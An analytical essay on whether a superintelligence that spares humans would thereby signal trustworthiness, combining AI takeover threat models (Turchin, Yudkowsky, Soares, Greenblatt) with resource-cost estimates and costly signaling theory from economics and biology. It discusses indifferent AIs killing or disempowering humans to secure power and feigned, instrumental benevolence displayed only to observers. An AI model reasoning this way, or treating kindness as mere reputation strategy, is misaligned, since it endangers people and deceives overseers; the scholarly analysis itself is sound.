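# Costly signaling and what a superintelligence's cheap kindness to humans would reveal

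## The claim that sparing humans would show an AI can be trusted

Costly signaling theory, from economics and biology, explains how an agent can show others a trait that they cannot see directly, such as wealth, health or honesty. The agent does something that would not be worthwhile for anyone who lacked the trait, so others infer that the agent has it. The theory applies to an argument that a handful of writers on artificial intelligence have developed since about 2007. They hold that even an AI with no concern for humans would have reason to leave them alive, because other powerful agents might learn of it and conclude that the AI is trustworthy. But keeping humans alive might take almost none of a very powerful AI's resources, in which case an untrustworthy AI could do it just as easily.

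### Superintelligence and indifference

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything that matters for power, from science and engineering to strategy and persuasion. The argument concerns a superintelligence that humans can no longer switch off or correct, so their survival depends on what it chooses to do. In this debate, sparing humanity means leaving humans alive with what they need to live, even if they have lost all say over their own future.

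The reputation argument does not rely on the common assumption that so intelligent a being would also be wise enough to be kind. It starts from what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means to an end, whatever that end is. A chess program can beat any human without having a view on whether chess is worth playing. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that pursues paperclips and nothing else. In the version that Turchin (2021) retells in *Message to Any Future AI*, someone asks the machine for a single paperclip, and it keeps making more to be sure that it has succeeded. Such a machine bears humans no ill will, but they consist of atoms that it could use for something else. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future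 AIs, makes the general point that powerful entities are often merely indifferent to weaker ones.

Even if a superintelligence understood morality better than humans do, it might not act on that understanding. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligences would recognize the reasons for respecting the norms of other advanced civilizations. He expects them to comply when those reasons are prudential, meaning that their own interests are at stake. When the reasons are moral, he thinks compliance may depend on whether they have moral motivation.

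An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight and spares humans only if this serves its other goals. A well-disposed AI gives human welfare some weight for its own sake. Not everyone thinks an indifferent AI is likely. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* grants that orthogonality is possible in the abstract but rejects it as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models, because such systems would carry the deep structure of human values. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a more modest route to survival, in which AIs endorse human welfare only slightly and sparing humans takes only some matter and computing power. If either view is right, humans survive because the AI is well-disposed, and the reputation argument isn't needed. That argument is meant for the harder case, in which the AI is indifferent and acts only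 for its own advantage.

### Who might be watching

An observer is any agent that learns how the AI treated humans and decides whether to trust it. The broadest description of who the observers could be is Bostrom's "cosmic host", meaning whatever entities have the preferences that prevail on the largest scale. His candidates include galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences and divine beings. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. He is much less confident that one exists in the part of the universe humans can see, which he thinks is arguably not even likely to contain another civilization. A host too far away ever to receive news from Earth could not learn how the AI treated humans, so it could not be an observer.

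Rival AIs are the least speculative of the possible observers. Turchin mentions a second AI that humans might have built in another country or in secret. Chakrabarti argues that an AI unsure of lasting dominance will want other agents to respect its property, and that seizing everything humans own would be a poor way to earn that respect. An AI may also have to consider how its own successors will treat it. Because nothing travels faster than light, it could not closely control the copies and subordinate systems it sent to distant stars, and some of them might drift toward different goals. Chakrabarti suggests that by sparing its makers, the AI would help establish a norm against eliminating one's creators, which would later protect it from its own creations.

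Another possible audience is alien civilizations, biological or artificial. Humans have sent out radio signals for decades, so aliens might already know that a human civilization existed. Chakrabarti adds that they might be able to tell whether the humans they meet are survivors or a population that the AI wiped out and later recreated. How far an AI could forge the evidence is a separate problem. The last possible audience is the operators of a simulation. The AI might be running inside a simulated world that someone built to test how it behaves, in which case destroying the simulated humans would count as failing.

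Some of these observers need a signal more than others. Whoever runs a simulation could read the AI's memory, or rerun the same situation with an AI convinced that no one was watching. Successors might inherit their maker's records. Two rival AIs might inspect each other's code, although an AI that opens its code to a stranger also exposes its weaknesses. Aliens meeting the AI for the first time would have the least other evidence about it, but they are also among the observers whose existence is most in doubt.

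### How the argument developed

The first attempts to persuade a future AI to spare humans were closer to threats than to appeals to its reputation. The online essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it to the SL4 message board in 2007. As Turchin recounts it, Nelson publicly promised that if humans built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate possible rogue AIs and switch off every copy that destroyed the simulated humans. A real rogue AI could then never be sure that it was not one of the copies. It would spare humans to avoid being switched off, rather than to show that it could be trusted.

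In the same year, J. Storrs Hall opened his book *Beyond AI* with a letter urging future machines to keep the primitive consciences humans had given them, because a conscience would help them cooperate with other AIs. Hall treated the other agents as possible partners, whereas Nelson's simulators held the AI captive. An AI that followed Hall's advice would really have a conscience rather than just behave well.

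Discussion of the threat version lasted longer. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discussed the simulation idea under the name "anthropic capture", and the AI researcher Nate Soares later wrote a rebuttal, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. In a paper on what he called the Hail Mary approach, Bostrom proposed giving an AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere. Turchin thought this required too much. In his view, the alien AIs need not supply any goals, and the mere possibility that one of them is observing would be enough.

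Turchin, who writes on life extension and threats to human survival, addressed his text to any future AI, especially an unfriendly one. It contains about forty arguments for sparing humans, though he thinks few of them are likely to persuade on their own. He asks the AI to "emulate" benevolence with one millionth of its resources, which for an AI that spanned the galaxy would be the energy of 100,000 stars. His main argument was at first about simulation. He puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 0.5, the chance that the simulation tests its behavior at 0.1, and the chance that the test is mainly of how it treats its creators at 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.005. Since benevolence would take only one millionth of the AI's resources, he calculates that it returns at least 5,000 times what the AI uses.

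Donald Hobson, commenting on an early draft, found a gap in this argument. An AI that values only what happens in the real world doesn't care what it does inside a simulation, so it will act as though its world is real even if it suspects otherwise. Turchin responded by basing the threat on reputation instead. An alien AI in the real world, or another AI that humans had built, might eventually discover that the rogue AI had betrayed its makers and find it "less trustworthy for any future deals".

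Turchin gives two reasons why an alien AI should care how another AI treated humans. The first is the proverb that people show their character in how they treat the weak, such as pets, children or employees. The second comes from Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveler stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a ride into town, but no longer needs to pay after arriving. Turchin thinks an AI is in a similar position, because humans created it hoping for good treatment in return, and it can now decline to treat them well. Its choice would be highly relevant to an observer wondering whether it honors agreements after it has received its benefit. The parallel is loose, however, since the AI never promised anything and did not ask to be made.

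Turchin proposes a three-party pact in which humans create the AI, the AI treats them well, and observers (aliens, simulation owners or the AI's own "grandchildren") agree to take its preservation of human values as evidence of benevolence. He estimates a roughly one percent chance that his message, or a better one, would make an unsafe AI safer.

Chakrabarti, a doctoral candidate at Goldsmiths in London, published his letter in April 2025. It revises a 2023 letter by four other writers, keeping some passages word for word while trying to remove human-centered assumptions from the arguments. It asks the AI to preserve both humans and the ecology they depend on. Chakrabarti makes the reputation claim directly, writing that good treatment of humans and other life on Earth "may signal trustworthiness to alien life forms", and that even a small chance of meeting them justifies the relatively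 small sacrifice. He is more doubtful in a footnote, where he observes that human intuitions about norms come from creatures with short lives and similar minds who live close together, and would probably not carry over to an AI without significant changes. If so, they may not carry over to an alien observer either, and the argument depends on what that observer infers.

### The argument step by step

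None of these writers sets the reasoning out in full. A reconstruction that fits all of them runs as follows:

1. Some observer exists, or may come to exist, whom the AI cannot simply overpower or ignore.
2. That observer may learn what the AI did with the humans.
3. The observer controls something that the AI wants, such as trade, peace or the continued running of a simulation.
4. The observer will treat the AI better if it spared the humans than if it destroyed them, because the observer takes the choice as evidence of whether the AI is trustworthy.
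5. The AI foresees all this.
6. Sparing the humans costs the AI less than the better treatment is worth to it, even after allowing for the chance that no observer ever turns up.
7. So the AI spares the humans, whether or not it cares about them.

The sixth step is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that an observer exists and finds out, *V* the share of the AI's resources that depends on winning the observer's trust, *d* the increase in the probability of winning it if the AI spares the humans instead of destroying them, and *c* the cost of sparing them. The AI gains by sparing them when

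*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*.

If *c* is Turchin's one millionth, the chance of an observer is one in a hundred, and a tenth of the AI's resources is at stake, then *d* need only exceed one in a thousand. The AI therefore has reason to spare humanity if doing so raises its chance of being believed by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The argument is appealing because sparing humanity would take so few resources that almost any benefit would justify it. Turchin's own calculation has the same form, except that he assumes that the test decides everything, which amounts to setting *d* and *V* to one.

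The obvious objection is that small probabilities can point in either direction, since there might also be an observer who admires ruthlessness or a simulator who switches off AIs that are too soft. Turchin replies that killing humans is irreversible, while an AI that spares them can still kill them later if a good reason appears. This is a sound reason to wait but a weaker reason to spare humans permanently, because an AI that keeps learning may one day become nearly certain that no observer or simulator exists. Bostrom similarly observes that some of humanity's prudential reasons for respecting cosmic norms may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better informed civilization might no longer have.

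The first three steps are claims about the universe that no one can currently settle. The second step would fail if the observer were forever out of reach, unless one adopts a decision theory on which an agent's choice can matter without causing anything. The fourth step concerns what a reasonable observer would infer from a particular act, and signaling theory bears directly on that question.

### The billionaire's tip

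Imagine that a billionaire has dinner with a woman who is deciding whether to go into business with him, and he tips the waiter twenty dollars. The woman, who is the observer, wants to know whether he deals honestly when money is at stake, but she cannot see this directly. Economists call such a hidden trait the agent's type. For the AI, the relevant type is whether it can be trusted to keep its agreements even when it would gain more by breaking them.

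Suppose that 95 out of 100 honest billionaires would leave such a tip with a prospective partner at the table, and that 90 out of 100 dishonest ones would too. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an act is from a trustworthy agent than from an untrustworthy one, here 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06. She should multiply her initial odds that he is honest by this number. If she started at even odds, the tip raises her probability that he is honest from 50 percent to a little over 51 percent. The tip was a real kindness to the waiter, but it barely separates the honest from the dishonest, because both could leave it without noticing the expense.

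Cheap kindness is help or restraint that uses a negligible share of the agent's resources. For someone with a billion dollars, Turchin's millionth would be a thousand dollars. The cheapness objection to the reputation argument is that if sparing humanity is cheap kindness, an untrustworthy AI that cares about its reputation can provide it as easily as a trustworthy one. An act is a credible signal only if trustworthy agents are sufficiently more likely to perform it than untrustworthy ones, and it is not clear that sparing humanity meets this condition. Defenders of the argument have granted that the policy may take so few resources that an observer could learn little from an AI's decision to adopt it.

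Turchin comes close to the same point when he distinguishes general benevolence, which he calls sincere, from instrumental benevolence, which an AI displays to an outside observer for practical reasons and drops once the observer has gone. He also holds that a real test of an AI's morality must leave it without proof of future punishment, so the hints that it is in a simulation must stay weak. Yet his own message aims to produce instrumental benevolence, and his pact then has observers accept the result as evidence of sincere benevolence.

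The two aims conflict. Assume that every trustworthy AI spares humans. If only one untrustworthy AI in a hundred also does so, the likelihood ratio is 100, and an observer who started at even odds that an AI is trustworthy ends up 99 percent confident that it is. If Turchin's message persuades half of the untrustworthy AIs, the ratio falls to 2 and the observer's confidence to 67 percent. If it persuades them all, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing. Many of Turchin's forty arguments have nothing to do with trust. He suggests, for instance, that humans might be useful for research or as something to trade. Each such argument, if it works, gives untrustworthy AIs another reason to keep humans alive, which makes human survival weaker evidence that an AI can be trusted.

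### Having a reason and giving information

This does not mean that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Whether the AI has a reason to spare humans is a separate question from whether observers would learn anything from its doing so. The literature tends to conflate the two because, in the reputation argument, the AI's reason for sparing humans depends on what observers would infer from it.

An AI that kept humans for the data they produce would have a reason to spare them, and an observer who knew of that reason would learn nothing about its honesty. But sparing humans can be informative even when the AI does not intend it as a signal. Suppose an AI is convinced that it is alone in the universe and spares humans out of concern for them, while indifferent AIs with the same conviction kill them. An alien who turned up unexpectedly would learn a good deal about the AI from the survivors,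 because the AI had not spared them to impress anyone. Observers therefore need to know what the AI believed about its audience as well as what it did.

Even when an AI expects an audience, it and the observer make different comparisons. If the billionaire in the restaurant left no tip, his prospective partner would have more reason to distrust him. On the same invented figures, 5 in 100 honest billionaires and 10 in 100 dishonest ones would leave nothing, so the partner's estimate of the chance that he is honest would fall from 50 percent to about 33 percent. Tipping raises that estimate by only one point, but not tipping would lower it by seventeen. He therefore has a sound reason to tip even though the tip is very weak evidence of his honesty. An indifferent AI could likewise spare humans to avoid the suspicion that destroying them would bring. Whether it has this reason depends on whether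 observers would regard the destruction of humanity as a mark of untrustworthy AIs in particular, or as something that a perfectly reliable trading partner with no interest in humans might also have done.

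## How much sparing humanity would cost

Turchin asks an AI to give one millionth of its resources, but he did not derive that figure from what humans need. Most writers who have estimated the share of resources that sparing humanity would take arrive at far smaller numbers. They usually assume that the AI controls at least the Sun's entire energy output, is in no hurry and has no rivals. An AI in a weaker position might have to give up several percent of its resources, or in some cases most of them.

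### A little sunlight

The best-known estimate starts from a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors dense enough to capture most of a star's light. A superintelligence might build one around the Sun to collect as much energy as possible. Earth would then freeze unless the AI let some light through.

Earth's share of the sunlight follows from its radius, *R*, and its distance from the Sun, *D*. By the time the light has traveled 1.5 × 10¹¹ meters to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*D*². Earth has a radius of 6.4 × 10⁶ meters and blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share is therefore

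π*R*² / 4π*D*² = (*R* / 2*D*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. That is some 2,200 times smaller than Turchin's millionth.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, converts this share into money. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. He was answering people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Readers objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, but he chose the causes, and Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault's wealth alone does not make him pay for anything in particular.

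Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it more simply in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. You could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house at negligible expense, but you almost certainly don't, because you have no reason to. A powerful AI would likewise need a reason to preserve humans, even if the expense were negligible.

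Trade would not necessarily give a superintelligence a reason to spare humanity. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. But the law doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land or sunlight it lives on. Yudkowsky's example is the horse, whose labor stopped being worth its hay once cars arrived.

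An AI that wanted nothing from humans themselves could still have a reason to spare them if doing so helped its reputation. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this kind of motive. They say that an AI will not spare humanity unless it cares enough about human survival "or its consequences", and the trust of other powerful agents would be such a consequence. Their argument refutes the claim that humans will survive simply because sparing them would take few resources, but it does not refute the reputation argument, which also offers a motive.

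Human bodies also use much less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. A person uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the human share is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be less than a twentieth of a cent. This counts only the energy in people's food, not the energy the AI would use to grow it or to keep people warm and supplied with air.

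### A gap in the swarm

The share of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ assumes that the AI loses exactly the light that falls on Earth. This would be difficult to arrange because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so a hole in the swarm would soon drift out of line with Earth. At Mercury's distance, a collector would circle the Sun in 88 days.

The AI could instead leave an empty belt around the whole swarm, in the plane of Earth's orbit, so that sunlight always reached Earth. A belt that extends a small angle *a* to either side of a sphere's equator covers a fraction sin *a* of its surface. If the Sun were a point, that fraction would be Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The belt would let through more than 90,000 times as much sunlight as Earth receives, so the equivalent share of Arnault's fortune would rise from $77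 to about $7 million.

But the Sun is more than 100 times as wide as Earth, and light from every part of its face has to get through. At Mercury's distance, the opening must extend about 430,000 kilometers to either side of the line between the centers of the Sun and Earth, an angle of 0.42 degrees as seen from the Sun. A permanent open belt of that width takes up 0.7 percent of the swarm. The same share of Arnault's wealth would be more than a billion dollars.

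Better engineering could recover nearly all of this loss. If the collectors turned edge-on whenever they crossed Earth's line of sight to the Sun, the only gap would be a moving hole covering 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm. Most of the light passing through the hole would still miss Earth, and a second set of collectors farther out could catch it. If they caught all of it, the loss would fall back to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best design thus loses about 16 million times less light than the crudest, and the assumption that matters most is how much effort the AI would put into the design.

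The AI would also have to keep its waste heat from warming Earth. Its machines would eventually turn the captured sunlight into heat, which would leave the swarm as infrared radiation. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that Earth would by default receive about as much of this infrared as it now receives in sunlight. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it absorbs, so doubling the heat would raise Earth's absolute temperature by about 19 percent, or more than 50 °C. The commenter thought the AI could aim the infrared elsewhere or shield Earth from it without giving up much more energy.

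A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would warm the planet. Earth stays cool by radiating heat into a cold sky, and the swarm would fill that sky with warm panels. A complete swarm would heat Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, reporting on work by the solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters. As a compromise, *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

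pv magazine reports that this partial swarm would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance. An AI that stopped there, and did nothing else to cool Earth, would give up the other 78 percent of the possible collecting area. It could probably avoid this very large sacrifice by cooling Earth. Peters thinks that humans would need some form of planetary temperature control even with a swarm beyond Earth's orbit, and an AI that could surround the Sun with solar panels could presumably cool one planet.

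### Before the AI leaves Earth

An AI that has only just taken power has power stations, mines and data centers on a planet it shares with humans, but no Dyson swarm. Civilization now uses about 20 trillion watts, so the 800 gigawatts in people's food would be 4 percent of the AI's energy supply. Farming, housing and transport would take much more energy, along with a lot of land.

Living things would be a source of energy. Soares says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure in years. His number is about right for land, but all the living matter on Earth holds roughly 2 × 10²² joules, a little more than the sunlight that reaches the planet in a day. An AI confined to Earth might find that energy useful, but one with a complete Dyson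 swarm would collect as much in about 50 microseconds.

An Earth-bound AI would be limited by waste heat before it ran short of fuel. All energy use ends in waste heat, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines how exponential growth in energy use would affect life on planets like Earth. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. By the fourth-root rule, machines that released one percent of that as heat would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C. Eight doublings of today's energy use would warm it by about 3 °C, and feedbacks such as extra water vapor would add to this.

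If the AI's industry doubled every year, it would reach that point in eight years. After that, it could keep growing on Earth only by overheating humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an indifferent AI to do this and to boil the oceans to cool its computers. As long as the AI had nowhere else to put its machines, sparing humans could mean giving up most of the power it might otherwise use.

But the AI would have its own reasons to leave Earth. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview with a researcher on advanced AI, describes the limit on waste heat as pushing industry off the planet. Computer chips have little need to be on Earth, and sunlight and minerals are more plentiful in space. The AI's growth may therefore conflict severely with human survival, but only for a short time.

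Humans could also be dangerous. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that the AI would find it easier to take them apart than to watch them forever. A reply to his essay points out that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the people themselves. If each person's guards drew 100 kilowatts, a thousand times what a human body uses, guarding 8 billion people would take 2 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output. An AI that controlled a star could easily supply that, but on Earth today the guards would need 40 times the world's energy supply. A weak AI would have to find a way to protect itself that used less energy, and killing people might be one.

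### The price of waiting

For an AI that plans to settle other galaxies, the main drawback of sparing humans is probably delay. It would have to avoid the fastest ways of using Earth's matter and getting rid of heat, so its first ships would leave later. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

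The expansion of the universe allows a rough check. A ship that left now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are currently within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume varies with the cube of distance, so the reachable region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of its volume per year. A month's delay shrinks it by 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, well inside Greenblatt's limit. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on Soares's essay that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He too expected a delay of about a month, or of hours or days if AI progress were as sudden as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

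Even these tiny shares are large amounts. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so a billionth of them is four galaxies, each with something like 100 billion stars. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI with a slight preference for human survival would not give up even one galaxy for it, just as someone who much prefers peaches to apples doesn't spend one percent of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up such a share. The objection is weaker against the reputation argument, because there the AI expects to get galaxies in return. Even if it valued every galaxy equally, it should give up one for the prospect of gaining more than one.

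The figure for delay also depends on the AI being extremely patient. Greenblatt recognizes that a month's delay might matter much more to some AIs. Suppose an AI values what it will get next year 3 percent less than the same thing today, a rate that human planners might use. A month's delay would then reduce the value of what it gets by a quarter of a percent, which is 2,500 times Turchin's millionth. Even an annual rate of 0.0012 percent would bring the loss from a month's delay up to one millionth. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to make deals with humans.

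Competition could make an AI lose even more by delaying. If two equally strong AIs have industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect humans, its rival becomes twice as large and its own share of the total falls from a half to a third. If that lead is permanent, the AI that paused loses a third of everything it would have had, whereas a lone AI would lose almost nothing from the same delay. Christiano thought that conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. The AIs could avoid the loss by all agreeing to slow down, but they would have to trust one another to keep the agreement.

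Greenblatt also says that an AI that is not yet secure might kill large numbers of people to improve its chances of taking over or holding on to power, and that a small motive to spare them would not stop it. Even after it had won, it might never get around to protecting them. Human organizations are bad at pursuing very small goals unrelated to their main work, and an AI might be too. He estimates a chance of around 20 percent that impatience, competition or this kind of neglect would prevent a small motive from protecting humans from the AI's industrial expansion.

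### What the AI would be giving

The forms of survival that would take the fewest resources are unattractive. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive could boil the oceans and house everyone in shelters. Greenblatt expects preserving Earth to take more resources than this, though still probably less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people only as uploads (computer emulations of their scanned brains) might take a trillionth or less. But he counts uploading as death for anyone who would not accept it on reflection.

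Leaving Earth intact also means leaving its matter unused. Most of the mass of the Sun's planets is in the gas giants, so Earth has only about 0.2 percent of the total, but it has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that was short of rock and metal would therefore give up much more by sparing Earth than one that could use hydrogen.

A share of space would be a different kind of gift, because no improvement in technology would make that share smaller. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a mature superintelligence could give humans an excellent life within whatever resources it allotted them, but that matter is scarce in the long run. One of the 4 billion reachable galaxies is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, about what the AI would lose by delaying its expansion for 17 months. A thousandth of reachable space would be 4 million galaxies.

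The table compares these costs. The second column gives the AI's situation and the third shows what the AI loses, because the percentages and fractions are not all shares of the same thing.

| What the AI provides | The AI's situation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | Runs on today's world energy supply | 4% of its power, before farming and housing |
| An Earth cool enough for humans | Industry confined to Earth and still growing | Possibly most of the power it could use there |
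| Food energy for 8 billion people | Commands the Sun | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Earth's sunlight, with no other light lost | Commands the Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| Earth's sunlight, through a permanent belt | One layer of collectors at Mercury's distance | 0.7% of the swarm (4 × 10⁻⁵ if the Sun were a point) |
| Warming of less than 3 °C, with no added cooling | Swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance | 78% of the collecting area |
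| A month's delay | Patient and without rivals | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of reachable space |
| A month's delay | Discounts the future by 3% a year | 0.25% of the value it expects |
| A month's delay | Racing an equal rival, with industry doubling monthly | A third of what it would have had |
| Survival as uploads only | Expanding through space | 10⁻¹² of its eventual resources, or less |
| One galaxy | Expanding through space | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of reachable galaxies |
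| A thousandth of reachable space | Expanding through space | 0.1% of reachable galaxies |

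## When an honest signal has to be costly

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can tell which applicants are able when every applicant claims to be. He answered that a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as less able workers find studying harder. Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi offered a similar explanation for the peacock's tail. Whether a signal is honest depends on how much it would cost a cheat to send, compared with what the cheat would gain. The lesson many researchers drew, that honest signals have to be costly, is therefore only partly right.

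### A degree that teaches nothing

Suppose half of all workers are able and the rest are less able. Employers will pay $150,000 over a contract to someone they believe is able and $100,000 to anyone else. A year of study costs an able worker $10,000 in fees, time and effort, and costs a less able worker, who finds studying harder, $20,000. Employers offer the higher pay to anyone with four years of study.

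An able worker gives up $40,000 to gain $50,000, so enrolling makes sense. A less able worker would have to give up $80,000 for the same $50,000, and so does not enroll. Employers find that everyone with a degree is able, so they have no reason to change their policy. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because no one can do better by changing only their own behavior, and it is separating because different types of worker act differently, which reveals their type.

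Let *G* be what a worker gains when employers believe they are able, *H* the cost of the degree to a high-ability worker and *L* its cost to a low-ability one. The degree separates them when

*H* < *G* < *L*.

With these figures, any requirement between two and a half and five years will separate more able workers from less able ones. If employers asked for two years, less able workers would enroll too, and employers would learn to ignore the degree. If they asked for six, no one would enroll. Either way, the result would be a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which all types act alike, so employers can't tell them apart.

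Types may also differ in what they gain from a signal rather than in what they pay for it, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain in *Undermining Mental Proof* (2025). Suppose the degree cost everyone $40,000, but employers soon recognized less able workers and dismissed them, so those workers gained only $20,000 from it. Again, only the able would enroll. In general, the signal must cost the low type more than that type gains from it, and cost the high type less than that type gains.

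Spence recognized that this way of sorting people can leave them worse off. If there were no degrees, employers in the example would pay everyone the average, $125,000. With degrees, able workers keep $110,000 after paying for their studies, and the rest get $100,000. The fourth year of study adds no information, because a three-year requirement would separate the two groups just as well.

### The peacock's handicap

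Zahavi, an Israeli ornithologist, claimed that signals are reliable because they are wasteful, an idea known as the handicap principle. A long tail should make it harder for a peacock to survive, so a male who has one and is still alive must be vigorous. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, quote his description of the handicap as "a kind of test imposed on the individual". He came to apply the principle to every kind of signal, including those between the cells of a single body. Thorstein Veblen had said much the same about the rich in 1899, when he argued that luxury goods and idle hours display wealth because only the wealthy can afford them.

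Most biologists were unconvinced. Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic evolution should produce males with one leg and one eye. In the first mathematical models, a female who chose a handicapped male passed his handicap on to her sons, which soon wiped out any advantage from choosing him. In 1977 Zahavi offered a different argument, that males adjust their displays to their condition because the same display costs a weak male more. This argument is close to Spence's model and requires unequal costs but no waste. Penn and Számadó think biologists were wrong to treat it as another version of the handicap principle.

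Alan Grafen's *Biological signals as handicaps* (1990) put the later argument into mathematical form. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and females judge his quality from the advertisement. The same amount of advertising harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen concluded that signals are honest, costly, and costlier for worse males, and he declared Zahavi's major claims "vindicated". Dawkins revised his view in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. John Maynard Smith, another early critic, publicly apologized to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting.

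### The hungry chick

Maynard Smith then devised a simpler version of Grafen's model, the Sir Philip Sidney game. It is named after the Elizabethan poet and soldier who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man while he lay injured on a battlefield. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe it as a game between a parent and its child. For example, the parent might be a bird that has some food and can keep it or give it to its chick. The chick is either needy or healthy, but the parent can't see which. The chick can cry or stay silent.

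In this example, a fed chick has a fitness, or expected reproductive success, of 1. Going without the food lowers a needy chick's fitness by 0.8 and a healthy one's by 0.3, while the parent loses 0.2 by giving it up. Because parent and chick share half their genes, evolution favors those that act as if the other's gains and losses counted half as much as their own. By that measure, the parent should feed a needy chick, since half of 0.8 is more than 0.2, but not a healthy one, since half of 0.3 is less.

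A healthy chick would still do better with the food. It would gain 0.3 and lose half of the parent's 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. A needy chick's net gain would be 0.7. If crying costs more than 0.2 and less than 0.7, only needy chicks cry, and the parent can rely on the cry. In general, honest signaling is stable when

*a* ≥ *c* + *kd* ≥ *b*,

where *a* and *b* are what a needy and a healthy chick lose by going hungry, *c* is the cost of crying, *d* is the parent's loss and *k* is their relatedness, here one half.

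Crying costs both chicks the same in this game, and they differ only in what they gain from it. A needy chick's cry therefore has to cost at least 0.2, because otherwise healthy chicks would cry too. The game became a standard illustration of the handicap principle.

### Honest signals that cost nothing

The needy chick's signal has to be costly only because the game assigns the same cost to both chicks. If able workers in the four-year degree example enjoyed studying so much that on balance it cost them nothing, while it still cost the less able $80,000, the degree would separate them just as well as before. This would be true even if able workers liked studying enough to enroll without any prospect of higher pay. Peter Hurd, Thomas Getty, Michael Lachmann, Számadó and others made the same point about animal signals from 1995 onward. Honesty depends on what would happen to a cheat, and if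 the threatened penalty is large enough, no one cheats and so no one incurs it.

Magnus Enquist described an example in 1985. Two animals of unknown strength compete for food, and each can give one of two calls, neither of which takes effort. A weak animal that gives the strong animal's call may scare off another weak one, but it may also end up fighting a strong one. If it stands to lose more from such fights than it gains by bluffing, it will give the weak call.

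*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* describes a computer simulation of microbes in which cooperating cells give off a basic signal at no cost, while cells that fake the signal bear a cost to produce it. Faking rarely evolved, and only where both signaling and responding cost very little. Begging by young birds might also be honest and cost nothing. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* explains that the cost could rise sharply once a chick starts to exaggerate. Researchers might then find a cost only by making chicks beg more than they need to, which is difficult because well-fed chicks don't beg on their own.

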